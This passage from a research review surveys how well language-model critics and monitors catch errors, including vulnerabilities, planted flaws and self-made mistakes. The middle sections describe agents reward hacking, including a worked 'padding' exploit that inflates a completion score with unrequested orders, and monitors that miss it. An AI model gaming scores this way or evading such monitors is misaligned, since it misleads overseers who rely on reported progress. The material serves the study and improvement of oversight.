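The model trained on BigVul flagged most of BenchVul, with a recall of 91% and a precision of 51%, so it had learned almost nothing that worked elsewhere. Bad data are a likely cause, since earlier research found that only a quarter of the changes labelled as fixes in BigVul actually fixed a vulnerability. The team used language models to filter its own collection, TitanVul, and a model trained on it scored higher on BenchVul than on TitanVul's own test. Models are unlikely to do better on outside data than on data like their training set, so BenchVul is probably the easier test. The comparison therefore reflects the quality and difficulty of the data as well as how well the models generalise. Since the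 collections already contain many of BenchVul's vulnerability types, the comparison mostly tests models on new examples of familiar types.

The combined collections held only 21 examples of hard-coded credentials, and the model trained on TitanVul reached an accuracy of 0.60 on that type. When the team added 100 artificial examples of every type, accuracy on hard-coded credentials rose to 0.83. This suggests that a small model needs examples even of a flaw visible in a single line. But only 21 real examples existed, so at least 29 of BenchVul's 50 examples of this type came from the same process that produced the extra training data. The model may partly have learned that process's style.

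Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, tested models on 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and the Chromium browser disclosed from May 2025 onwards, after the release of the four open language models in the test. These gave 263 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. A model passed a pair if it flagged the vulnerable version and accepted the fix, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. The best language model passed 5.75%, and the best of the older detectors trained for the task passed 5.34%. One detector flagged every vulnerable function but also nearly all the others, and it passed no pairs. Models score far below chance when they usually give both versions the same verdict, as with the medical notes in Zhang and Beheshti's study.

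These flaws were recent, but their kinds may well have been familiar to the models. Two of the flaws that Lu and Lagaisse print are a corrupted stack and a use after free, which are kinds of bug programmers have known about for decades. The test was also hard because each model saw only one function and had to answer briefly, and the one model with an optional reasoning mode had it switched off. A current agent that can read the whole project and run the code has a much better chance of finding such flaws.

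Rare types of bug are closer to the case of a type absent from training. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model written rules drawn from past vulnerabilities. For example, the system extracted a rule from an old fix in a messaging library: a program making a secure connection must check that the certificate matches the server's name. With this rule, the model found that a web filter called e2guardian lacked the same check.

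To see how the method coped with rare flaws, the team ranked 62 CWE types by how often they appeared in the test set and split the list in half. They counted a flaw as found only if the model also identified its cause:

| Method | 31 common types | 31 rare types |
|---|---|---|
| VulInstruct | 38.4% | 28.8% |
| GPTLens | 25.8% | 24.9% |
| VulTrial | 21.4% | 14.4% |

All three methods did worse on rare types, and VulInstruct's lead over GPTLens shrank from 12.6 points on common types to 3.9 on rare ones, possibly because rare types have fewer past cases to draw rules from. But the rare half contained only 8.3% of the flaws, or about 36 functions, so the lead there is only one or two functions. These types were also rare in the test set, not absent from what the models had read. The drop may show that uncommon flaws are harder to find, whether or not a critic has seen similar ones.

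### The flaws that AI has found in the field

The vulnerabilities AI discovers cluster in a few types, as we might expect if critics could find only familiar kinds of error. Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, compared 186 vulnerabilities publicly credited to AI with all 40,323 published in 2026 up to the time of the count. Memory corruption made up 50.1% of the types assigned to the AI-found flaws, against 18.4% overall, while injection made up 4.2%, against 23.0%. Verma works for Securin, a security company, and elsewhere the article gives the memory corruption shares as 57.7% and 19.0% without explaining the difference. The exact numbers are doubtful, but such a large contrast is probably real.

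It doesn't follow that AI is better at seeing memory corruption. The number of published flaws of kind k is roughly

Nₖ × rₖ × cₖ

where Nₖ is the number of such flaws in the code that people searched, rₖ is the critic's recall on them, and cₖ is the chance that someone confirms and publishes a flaw once the critic has flagged it. Suppose the code contains 100 memory flaws and 100 injection flaws, and the critic notices 40 of each. If people confirm 90% of the memory flaws but only 30% of the others, they publish 36 and 12. Memory corruption then accounts for 75% of the total, although the critic saw both kinds equally well.

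N and c are probably both skewed towards memory corruption. Operating systems and browsers are attractive targets, and much of their code is in C and C++, where a programmer can easily misuse memory. The full list of vulnerabilities also includes many in web applications written in languages that manage memory automatically. The team behind Claude Mythos Preview concentrated on memory flaws partly because a tool could confirm them. Competitions have a similar focus. The US defence research agency DARPA supplied the five projects on which Nie and colleagues tested their system, and all seven types in scope for C and C++ concerned memory or integer overflow.

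Recall may still differ between types of flaw. *VULPO* (2025) compared several language models and found that all did relatively well on unchecked buffer copies and integer overflows but poorly on improper access control. A likely reason is that writing outside a buffer is wrong in every program, while access rules, such as who may read a customer's invoice, depend on the business. A critic given only the code may have no way to determine those rules, and a tool that watches for crashes can't confirm a violation. A fair comparison would give critics the access rules along with programs containing known flaws of both types, and measure recall on each type.

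Even a perfect count of this sort could not show whether AI has found a new kind of error, because whoever labels a flaw normally picks from the types already in the catalogue. A new kind would be labeled as the closest existing type or a very broad one. To find it, someone would have to read the individual reports and check whether the label explains how the flaw works.

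## Noticing something unfamiliar and judging it to be an error

To report an error, a critic has to notice the odd feature, judge that it breaks the standard, and explain why. It can fail at any of these steps, and a count of missed errors doesn't show which.

Radiologists also look at many of the lung nodules, or small growths, that they miss. Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, the radiologist never looked at the nodule in about 30% of the errors. In another 25%, the radiologist looked for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers counted as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer and still decided wrongly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* says researchers traditionally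 thought these three kinds of failure were about equally common, so the exact split is uncertain.

Language models have no exact equivalent of eye tracking, but Wiryadi's probes come close because they detected signals that the models' answers left out. A simpler method is to read the explanation the critic gives with its verdict. If the explanation describes the odd feature correctly, the critic must have noticed it.

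### An exploit that nobody named

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) used explanations in this way to study critics that watch AI agents for reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. The agent must match four fictional orders with delivery records. For each order, it records the quantity delivered, cites the evidence, and marks the order complete. Its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The software is designed to let the agent cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking orders complete without supporting evidence.

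An honest agent can also score too highly. If it records wrong quantities for two of the four orders and marks all four complete, it still scores 100%. To distinguish this from cheating, a program replays the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the software and checks whether the agent used either exploit. If so, the program undoes only that exploit in the final state, for example by putting the removed orders back. If the score then falls, the exploit had inflated it. The resulting labels describe what the agent did, not what it intended.

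The stronger critic did better on the known exploits. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of 14 episodes with an exploit attempt and flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. With the same prompt and evidence, Llama 3.1 8B caught 4 of the 14 and flagged no honest failures. With another prompt, Llama caught 13 but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. A program with two rules, one for each exploit, caught all 14 with one false alarm.

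Kezendirane also tested an exploit that neither the rules nor any prompt named. An agent can add orders that the task didn't ask for and complete those. Suppose it has finished two of the four required orders, which gives a score of 2/4, or 50%. It adds two others and finishes them, and the score rises to 4/6, or 67%, although no more of the required work is done. In general, adding e finished orders to a list with c of n complete raises the score by

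(c + e)/(n + e) − c/n = e(n − c) / (n(n + e))

which is positive whenever some required order is unfinished. Taking the extra orders off the list returns the score to 50%.

The main test used 25 scripted episodes of this padding and 25 honest failures, in which the agent got two required orders wrong:

| Critic and evidence | Padding flagged | Honest failures flagged | Explanations of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
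| Gemini, full log, manipulation defined by effect | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 | All 25 mention the extra work |
| Llama 8B, full log | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | All 25 claim that the agent removed required orders |
| Llama 8B, log plus a summary of each change | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 | Allege actions that never happened |
| Two fixed rules | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | None |

Gemini flagged no padding under any combination of two prompts and two sets of evidence, though 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra work. (That count comes from a keyword search, and Kezendirane read only some of the explanations to check it.) Under one prompt, only the two known exploits counted as manipulation, so Gemini was following instructions. The other prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without corresponding real progress, but Gemini still described the extra orders and passed the episodes.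 It flagged seven of the honest failures, so a general reluctance to flag doesn't explain this.

Llama seems to have reacted to the change in the list but misread an addition as a removal, in effect mistaking the new exploit for a familiar one. It flagged the exploit reliably, but the test included no honest agent that added an order for a good reason, and Llama might well have flagged that agent too. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts a catch only if the stated reason is right, then subtracts the false-alarm rate on matched correct work. On a similar measure, Llama with the full log would score zero instead of 100%.

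Gemini's verdict is also easier to defend than its zero suggests. The agent processed the extra orders correctly, so a reader could think it had made "real progress". Padding is manipulation only if progress means progress on the required orders, which is the natural reading of the task but one the critic had to infer.

This is weak evidence about very new errors. People have long raised averages by adding easy cases, and pretraining text surely describes the trick, so padding is probably at level 3 on the novelty scale. The experiment also used only one task, one scripted version of one exploit, and one stronger model set to do minimal thinking. But the exploit is realistic. In another study, a small agent tried padding unprompted in 9 of 288 submitted episodes, though the padding raised the score in only one.

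### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Correct flags often come with false explanations in code review too. *Beyond True or False* (2026) reports that 30.3% of correct verdicts in its vulnerability detection tests rested on wrong logic. In one case, a model correctly called a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`, which writes formatted text. The flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, which copies text, but the model described that call as good practice. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning faults were about as frequent behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones.

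If a test on a held-out kind of error counts every flag on a faulty program as a success, it will include flags the model raised over some familiar-looking feature near the error.

### Seeing a fault and letting it pass

Models can misjudge even familiar errors. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes model graders that identify a fatal error in a university-level proof but still award generous partial credit. In a case from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a student defined a graph wrongly and then applied a theorem to it, which made the application meaningless. The grader added up credit for the separate parts as if the definition were correct. Grading the proof several times and combining the results didn't help, because the grader gave nearly the same score each time. *BadScientist* (2025) found similar behavior in model reviewers of scientific papers, some of which raised concerns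 about a paper's integrity but still scored it highly enough to accept.

These graders recognised the fault but gave it too little weight. Gemini didn't call the padding a fault at all. In a study of technical definitions, critics made errors of judgement in both directions.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took definitions from an international standard and falsified 4,618 of them. A program deleted a qualifying phrase where it could, and otherwise replaced words with related but wrong ones. The models had to say whether each definition was correct and explain their answer. They also judged the originals. The last column below is the difference between the first two, in percentage points:

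| Model | False definitions rejected | Correct definitions rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 63.0% | 25.4% | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 94.4% | 62.2% | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 96.1% | 66.8% | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano, without reasoning | 89.6% | 67.1% | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 92.1% | 77.8% | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 96.2% | 83.7% | 12.5 |

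Most of the models found a large share of the false definitions, but they also rejected many correct ones. Opus found the fewest false definitions but was the best at distinguishing them from correct ones.

Opus also noticed a problem and dismissed it more often than the other models did. Ejaz and colleagues read 50 of its misses and judged that in 62% of them it had engaged with the altered part and then accepted the definition. For example, demand paging moves pages of data from auxiliary storage "to main storage" only when a program needs them. The falsified definition left out those three words. Opus accepted it while explaining that the pages go into main memory, restoring the missing phrase itself.

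GPT-5.2 with reasoning did the same with standby redundancy, in which spare parts stay idle until a primary part fails. The altered definition no longer said which part had to fail, and GPT-5.2 filled in that detail when it paraphrased the definition. But it more typically erred by judging too strictly. In 62% of the sampled cases where it rejected a correct definition, its criticism was coherent and accurate but called for more precision than the standard requires.

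Whether a definition with a missing phrase is false depends on how complete it has to be. Ejaz and colleagues treated every altered definition as incorrect, but in the prompt they asked only whether the definition was correct. Some of Opus's acceptances are reasonable if "correct" means roughly right. Formal logic leaves less room for such disagreement. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives a derivation that concludes "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it, perhaps because they filled in the rule themselves.

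Knowing a subject well can make a critic worse at noticing what is missing from a piece of work. If the critic fills in the gap without noticing, derivation fails because the critic checks its own improved version instead of what was written.

### What it helps to name

If a critic notices a feature but doesn't count it as an error, telling it which kinds of error count might help. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with explanations of moral judgements about pictured situations. They altered sound explanations by removing a step that the conclusion needed, making a step contradict an earlier one, or adding an invented detail. A model then looked for errors under three prompts. The first, a generic prompt, asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The second defined all three types of error, and the third also told the model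 to check for a missing premise.

| Prompt | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| List of error types | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Omissions targeted | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Listing the error types raised the share of omissions found by 48 percentage points without adding false alarms. The model could evidently find most of the omissions but didn't when asked for errors in general. The list may have directed its search, or it may have made clear that a missing premise counts as an error. The experiment can't separate these effects, because the generic prompt mentions a "factual or logical error" without making clear whether an incomplete argument qualifies.

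Targeting omissions further did more harm than good. The model found 11 points more of them, but its false alarms rose by 30 points and it missed more errors of the other types. It seems to have become too quick to report omissions.

The list can't cover new kinds of error, because nobody can list a kind they haven't thought of. Park and colleagues acknowledge that what a critic catches depends partly on whether its operator already suspects that type of error. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where graders' rubrics, or lists of criteria that a good answer should meet, missed clinically important errors that their writers hadn't anticipated. Adding criteria for specific errors caught some of them, but the new criteria also flagged the original answers.

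A list of broader error types might still help. For example, "something the argument needs is missing" covers many kinds of gap that nobody has described individually. Park and colleagues didn't test this, because the omissions in their experiment were of the type the prompt defined. A better test would list broad types and plant errors that fit none of the examples.

### Training on other exploits

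Training could also teach a critic what to count as an exploit, though models are good at spotting clear cases without that training. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found a model judge highly effective at detecting unambiguous reward hacking in programming tasks. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined examples of reward hacking from eleven public collections and tested six models on a subset. The best model reached an AUC of 0.962 with no training for the task.

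They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a transcript showed reward hacking. In each run, they left one of six collections out of training and tested the model on it. The average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. AUC rose by 0.005 to 0.239 on five collections but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the sixth, School of Reward Hacks.

A new collection may not contain a new kind of exploit. School of Reward Hacks contains tasks with an obvious flaw in how they are scored, and Quan and colleagues sorted its exploits into two broad categories: answers written to score well on a superficial measure, such as a count of positive words, and answers that pass a check without solving the problem. The collection on which training helped most contains the same two categories. Leaving out either collection therefore kept both categories in training, yet the results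 went in opposite directions. The source clearly mattered, as it did for critics trained on planted errors. So this is mainly a test at level 2, although narrower kinds within a category may have been new.

The answer format mattered even more. Training on free-form transcripts lowered the AUC on multiple-choice examples from 0.587 to 0.445, and training on multiple-choice examples lowered the AUC on free-form transcripts from 0.783 to 0.492. The model had apparently learned something specific to each format that didn't help with the other. Kezendirane notes that monitors trained on hacks that researchers prompted also often fail on hacks that arise during reinforcement learning.

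*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to testing held-out kinds. It trained detectors on one form of gaming and tested them on others. Detectors transferred fairly well between flattering the user and writing overlong answers, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. When either training or testing involved gaming a coding task, AUCs were only 0.55 to 0.62. Better transfer between flattery and overlong answers makes sense because both exploit what a reader likes, whereas gaming a coding task exploits a test program. But the coding examples also differ in subject and format, so the unfamiliar kind of gaming may not be the only reason for the weaker transfer.

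### Comparison, longer reasoning and effects

Critics detect more errors when they compare cases side by side. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested critics on 517 transcripts of coding agents at work. Of these, 249 were sound and the rest contained exploits of 54 kinds, but the critics weren't told what the kinds were. The best critic on single transcripts, GPT-5.2, reached an F1 of 45%, averaged over the hacked and sound classes, and 63% when it judged transcripts in groups. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most, 34 points in groups of ten. On single transcripts it had raised no false alarms but missed most of the exploits.

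Part of the difference may come from the share of faulty transcripts in the groups, which affects F1. Critics also identified the kind of exploit better when more of the group's transcripts were sound, over a range from 25% to 90%. This suggests that comparison works by showing the critic what normal work looks like. If so, an exploit that most agents in a group use could pass as normal.

The comparison did not correct every failure of judgment. Critics still dismissed exploits as engineering deficiencies when the group contained contrasting examples, even with a more directed prompt. They also excused exploits because the user in the transcript had accepted the result.

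Comparison can also reveal exploits that nobody was looking for. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) scores answers by the reasoning effort behind them. Grouping a dataset by those scores revealed unknown loopholes. A person or another model then has to decide what the answers in each group have in common and whether that shared feature is an error.

Nobody has tried comparison on Kezendirane's padded orders. Gemini had already noticed the extra orders, so showing it an ordinary episode to make them stand out would probably achieve little. A more useful comparison would be with an agent that completed the same two required orders and added nothing. That agent would score 50% and the padding agent 67% for the same required work, which would make the inflation easy to see.

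The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. In the study of definitions, GPT-5.2 detected false definitions equally well with and without reasoning, but with reasoning it rejected fewer correct ones and, in the sampled responses, explained its correct verdicts better. Both reasoning models also accepted 78 false definitions that at least one of the other models rejected. Ejaz and colleagues suggest that reasoning may have hurt in these cases, but the evidence is weak because the other models rejected most definitions, including correct ones, and so would often have rejected a false one without recognizing its error.

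Quan and colleagues also trained their small model with reinforcement learning to reason before giving a probability. On School of Reward Hacks, where yes-or-no training had done so much harm, the AUC rose by 0.018, which was not statistically significant. About a third of the answers hit the length limit before finishing, so this wasn't a good test of longer reasoning. Kezendirane ran Gemini only at its minimal thinking setting, and so did not test whether more thinking would have changed its verdict on padding.

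An effect-based definition doesn't need to name the exploit, but it failed in Kezendirane's test. One difficulty is that the effect alone doesn't separate cheating from honest error. An agent that mistakenly records a wrong quantity and marks the order complete has also raised its score without real progress. The prompt therefore had to add that wrong quantities and unfinished tasks aren't manipulation in themselves. Gemini may have given that exception too much weight, since an agent that pads its list also leaves its task unfinished.

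Kezendirane suggests asking the critic to recompute the score without the suspicious action, though nobody has tested this yet. For padding, the critic would remove the two extra orders, get 2/4 instead of 4/6, and see that the required work was unchanged. This replaces a vague judgement about manipulation with a small calculation. The critic still has to choose which action to undo, but Gemini singled out the extra orders in most of its explanations.

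## When the model critiques its own work

When a model reviews its own output, it has the same knowledge it had while writing, so whether it can find an error depends on why it made the error. It is more likely to notice a slip, where it had the knowledge to get the work right but didn't use it, than an error caused by a gap in its knowledge. Similarly, someone who can spell "necessary" but mistypes it will probably notice on rereading, while someone who thinks the word has two c's will read the misspelling as correct.

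A model critiquing its own work should be able to catch slips, but a gap in its knowledge that causes an error also hides that error. New kinds of error can come from either slips or gaps. A model that misapplies a notation defined in its prompt has slipped, even if nobody has described that misuse before. But a model trained only on text from before 2018 might have designed a processor with the Spectre flaw because it assumed, as experts did, that work the processor discarded was harmless. The same assumption would have led it to approve the design.

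This argument doesn't always hold, though, because producing an answer and checking it can require different knowledge. Suppose a puzzle asks for values of nine true-or-false variables that satisfy a long list of conditions. Someone with no idea how to find a solution can still check one by going through the conditions in turn. But a model that has learned the wrong date for an event has nothing to check it against unless it can look the date up. Similarly, when the small models that Wu and colleagues trained on multiplication redid a hard step, they got the same wrong answer.

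### Producing, judging and explaining

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, made an early attempt to measure these abilities separately. They trained OpenAI models to summarise some aspect of a passage, to say whether a summary had a flaw, and to write critiques. Each model learned all the tasks together, so anything it learned for writing summaries was also available for criticising them. People found about 50% more flaws when they had the critiques than when they didn't.

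The team then compared three quantities. Generation was the average quality of the model's answers. For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and the team kept the one the model rated less likely to be flawed. For critique, the team chose between two answers by how serious a flaw the model's critique identified, with people judging whether the critique was valid. The team also ran the comparison on artificial tasks such as addition and logic puzzles, where a program did the judging.

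Choosing by either method beat the average answer, except on tasks that a model couldn't do at all. This exception is little evidence that a gap in a model's knowledge also stops it from noticing the resulting errors, because choosing between two wrong answers can't help however good the checking is. On summaries and logic puzzles, the models judged answers better than they explained what was wrong with them. The reverse was true on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the difference didn't shrink as models grew, and Saunders and colleagues concluded that large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques. They also mention that a model could rate an answer as poor because its style resembles that of a careless writer, without having found any flaw.

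### The same error in two places

A failure to correct an error could come from a slip or a gap, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated them by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the model's own reply begins with a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. The text is the same, and only the markers showing who is speaking differ. The "blind spot" is

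1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model ends with the right answer. A model that recovers from 90% of errors in the user's message but only 30% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 67%.

There were three sets of errors: wrong answers to trivial questions, mistakes that a model had planted in solutions to grade-school problems, and natural mistakes that a model had made on harder mathematics. Tsui tested fourteen open models that don't reason at length before answering. Their average accuracies were:

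| Where the error was | Trivial questions | Grade-school problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

The open models' blind spot averaged 64.5%, compared with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, which are closed models. On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, had little or no blind spot.

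Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the fine-tuning collections used for ordinary models, the typical example contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections of reasoning, the typical example contains between 30 and 170 of them. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 of these reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, yet the improvement showed up on mathematical errors, so the habit of reconsidering evidently carries over from one subject to another.

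These experiments measure slips almost by design, since the blind spot consists of errors that the model can correct when they appear elsewhere. The errors were also of ordinary kinds, such as miscounting by one or misreading a problem. A model that overcomes its blind spot is using knowledge it already had, which is little evidence of whether it could find an error of a new kind. Because every answer in the benchmark is wrong, the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

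In a smaller test, Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's message. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set of questions. Tsui treats this as the minimum share that were slips, but the true share could be slightly lower, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. The rest may have been gaps, or slips that the model missed in both places. Making an error appear to be the user's helped far less with these natural errors than with inserted ones.

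Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical cause for the blind spot. They describe how a small disturbance in the model's activations passes from each step of writing to the next, and combine all the steps into one matrix. The matrix's spectral radius, ρ, indicates whether disturbances eventually grow or fade when the matrix is applied repeatedly. They state that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1, and report that the theory's predictions closely fit measured blind spots. However, the theory has trouble explaining why "Wait" helps. It requires the word's effect on the activations to exceed (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is zero or negative whenever ρ ≥ 1, so almost any word should cure the blind spot wherever it exists. The proof also assumes that a user's error enters the model differently from the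 model's own, although in Tsui's test the model reads both as text. The explanation from training data has better support.

### Making a model more critical

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* examines what happens inside a model that recovers from an error without mentioning it. The researchers inserted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into models' reasoning on grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, three DeepSeek-R1 models finished their reasoning with the mistake uncorrected and then gave the right final answer.

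The same models rarely recovered from natural errors. Judging by the paper's figures, when their own reasoning on such problems ended wrong, they gave the right answer only 7% to 11% of the time. Reasoning models can correct some errors as they go, so those that remain are probably the ones the model is least able to detect. Inserted mistakes, by contrast, are usually ones the model wouldn't have made.

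To find what distinguished the recoveries, the researchers ran 1,000 problems twice, once with an inserted error and once with sound reasoning. They kept to pairs in which both final answers were right, and recorded the activations h while the model wrote those answers. The critique vector is the average difference:

v = average of (h with inserted error − h with sound reasoning)

They could then add αv to the activations while the model did another task. A positive α should make the model more critical, and a negative α less so. The words the vector made more likely included "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly".

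The vector came from grade-school arithmetic, but it also affected error detection on ProcessBench, whose problems go up to olympiad level. With α = 1, all four models located errors about 5 percentage points more often, and with negative values of α they did worse. On a set of varied logic tasks, the smallest model's success on flawed solutions rose from 52% to 56%. Some models also rejected more correct solutions, but F1 still rose overall.

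A critic that merely flags more work will catch more errors of every kind, including new ones, but it will also raise more false alarms, so catching more new errors doesn't by itself show that it has become better at recognizing them. The gain in F1 suggests that the vector did more than make the model flag more work. In one printed example, the unsteered model accepted 7 + 2 + 20 = 30, while the steered model rechecked the sum and got 29. Such rechecking could help a critic catch a new kind of error if it knows the relevant rule but failed to apply it, though it can't supply a rule the critic lacks.

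The results on AIME, a hard math competition, fit this limit. With the vector added, the models gave at most two more correct answers out of 30, and often no more. The researchers suggest that errors there reflect missing knowledge more than failed checks. They did not sort errors by kind, so it is still unknown whether the vector helps with held-out kinds. An experimenter could test this by measuring recall on a held-out kind with and without the vector, adjusting the critic's threshold to keep the false-alarm rate the same.

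### Errors that models share

If a model can't detect its own gaps, a different model can review its work, but how much this helps depends on whether the second model has the same gaps. Suppose two critics each miss 40% of errors. Together they miss only 16% if their misses are independent, but still 40% if they miss the same errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how far models' mistakes coincide. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so the measure corrects for accuracy:

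κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than that, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike. Across 130 models, κ rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

Similar mistakes also affect judging. Nine models judged whether other models' written answers were correct, without seeing a reference answer, and they gave higher scores to models more like themselves. The effect remained after controlling for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B.

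In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes. In one collection of multiple-choice results from 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark another's, they counted wrong answers that both models gave as correct, and so overrated models weaker than the one used for marking.

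Part of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option attracts many models, and if the answer key is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for giving the right answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the effect of wrong answer keys on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. The errors of its 15 small models correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values.

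Other recent studies also find a lot of overlap, but they agree less about whether a different developer helps. In the estimation study, models from the same family were no more alike than models from different families. But *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studied 17 models that answer questions about images, found correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Statistically, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

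This overlap affects majority votes most. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A team of critics doesn't need to vote, because one well-explained objection is enough to prompt a closer look. But with 15 models choosing from a few options, some of the answers that only one model got right were probably guesses. In a review, an objection that one critic guessed at would usually be a false alarm.

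Although models' mistakes overlap, another model can be better at checking work than the model that produced it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by a model from another family often improved results more than self-checking did. Stronger models were worse at checking their own work and better at checking work from other families. This is compatible with strong models sharing more mistakes, because models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, which hurts self-checking most, and a weaker model's work still contains many mistakes that a strong checker can correct.

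*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on critique. The study used 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by Opus in a new session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Opus found 64 (42.7%). The mixed pair missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if the two reviewers' misses had been independent.

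The mixed pair's advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well. The scoring is also rough, because a program matched the reviews to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. The Opus reviews in this comparison also happened to include its most successful run. More importantly, judging by Song's logs, Opus planted the errors itself and recorded the correct versions. It therefore had the knowledge to recognise at least most of these errors, so its misses in review look more like oversights than missing knowledge. The experiment shows that a second reviewer can catch errors the first overlooked, but it hardly tests whether the second can supply knowledge the first lacks.

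To find a new kind of error, a second model would need information the first lacks. Developers train their models on much the same public text, so a kind of error that isn't described in one model's training data is likely to be missing from another's.

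## Errors found by AI in published research

When a published paper contains an error, its authors have missed it, and usually expert reviewers have too. The error also arose naturally, so it has none of the signs that a planted one can leave. In August, Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reported that AI agents were proving adept at finding such errors in decades-old papers and reference databases.

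An error that experts missed may still be ordinary, because reviewers miss many errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment in which researchers planted nine significant errors in reports of clinical trials. Reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none. A model could find more errors than they did just by reading every line with the same care.

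Published papers don't come with a list of their errors, so researchers have made their own lists by collecting errors that authors admitted and planting errors in good papers.

### Errors that authors admitted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built an early benchmark called SPOT from 83 recent papers. They took error reports from authors' withdrawal notes on preprints and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers. They kept only the 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, of which 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. Each critic received the text and images of a paper and had to list every error in it. A flag counted as correct if it gave the right location and another model judged that it described the acknowledged error.

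The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a listed error. The errors it found varied a good deal between runs. With four attempts at each paper, it found 37.8% of the listed errors at least once.

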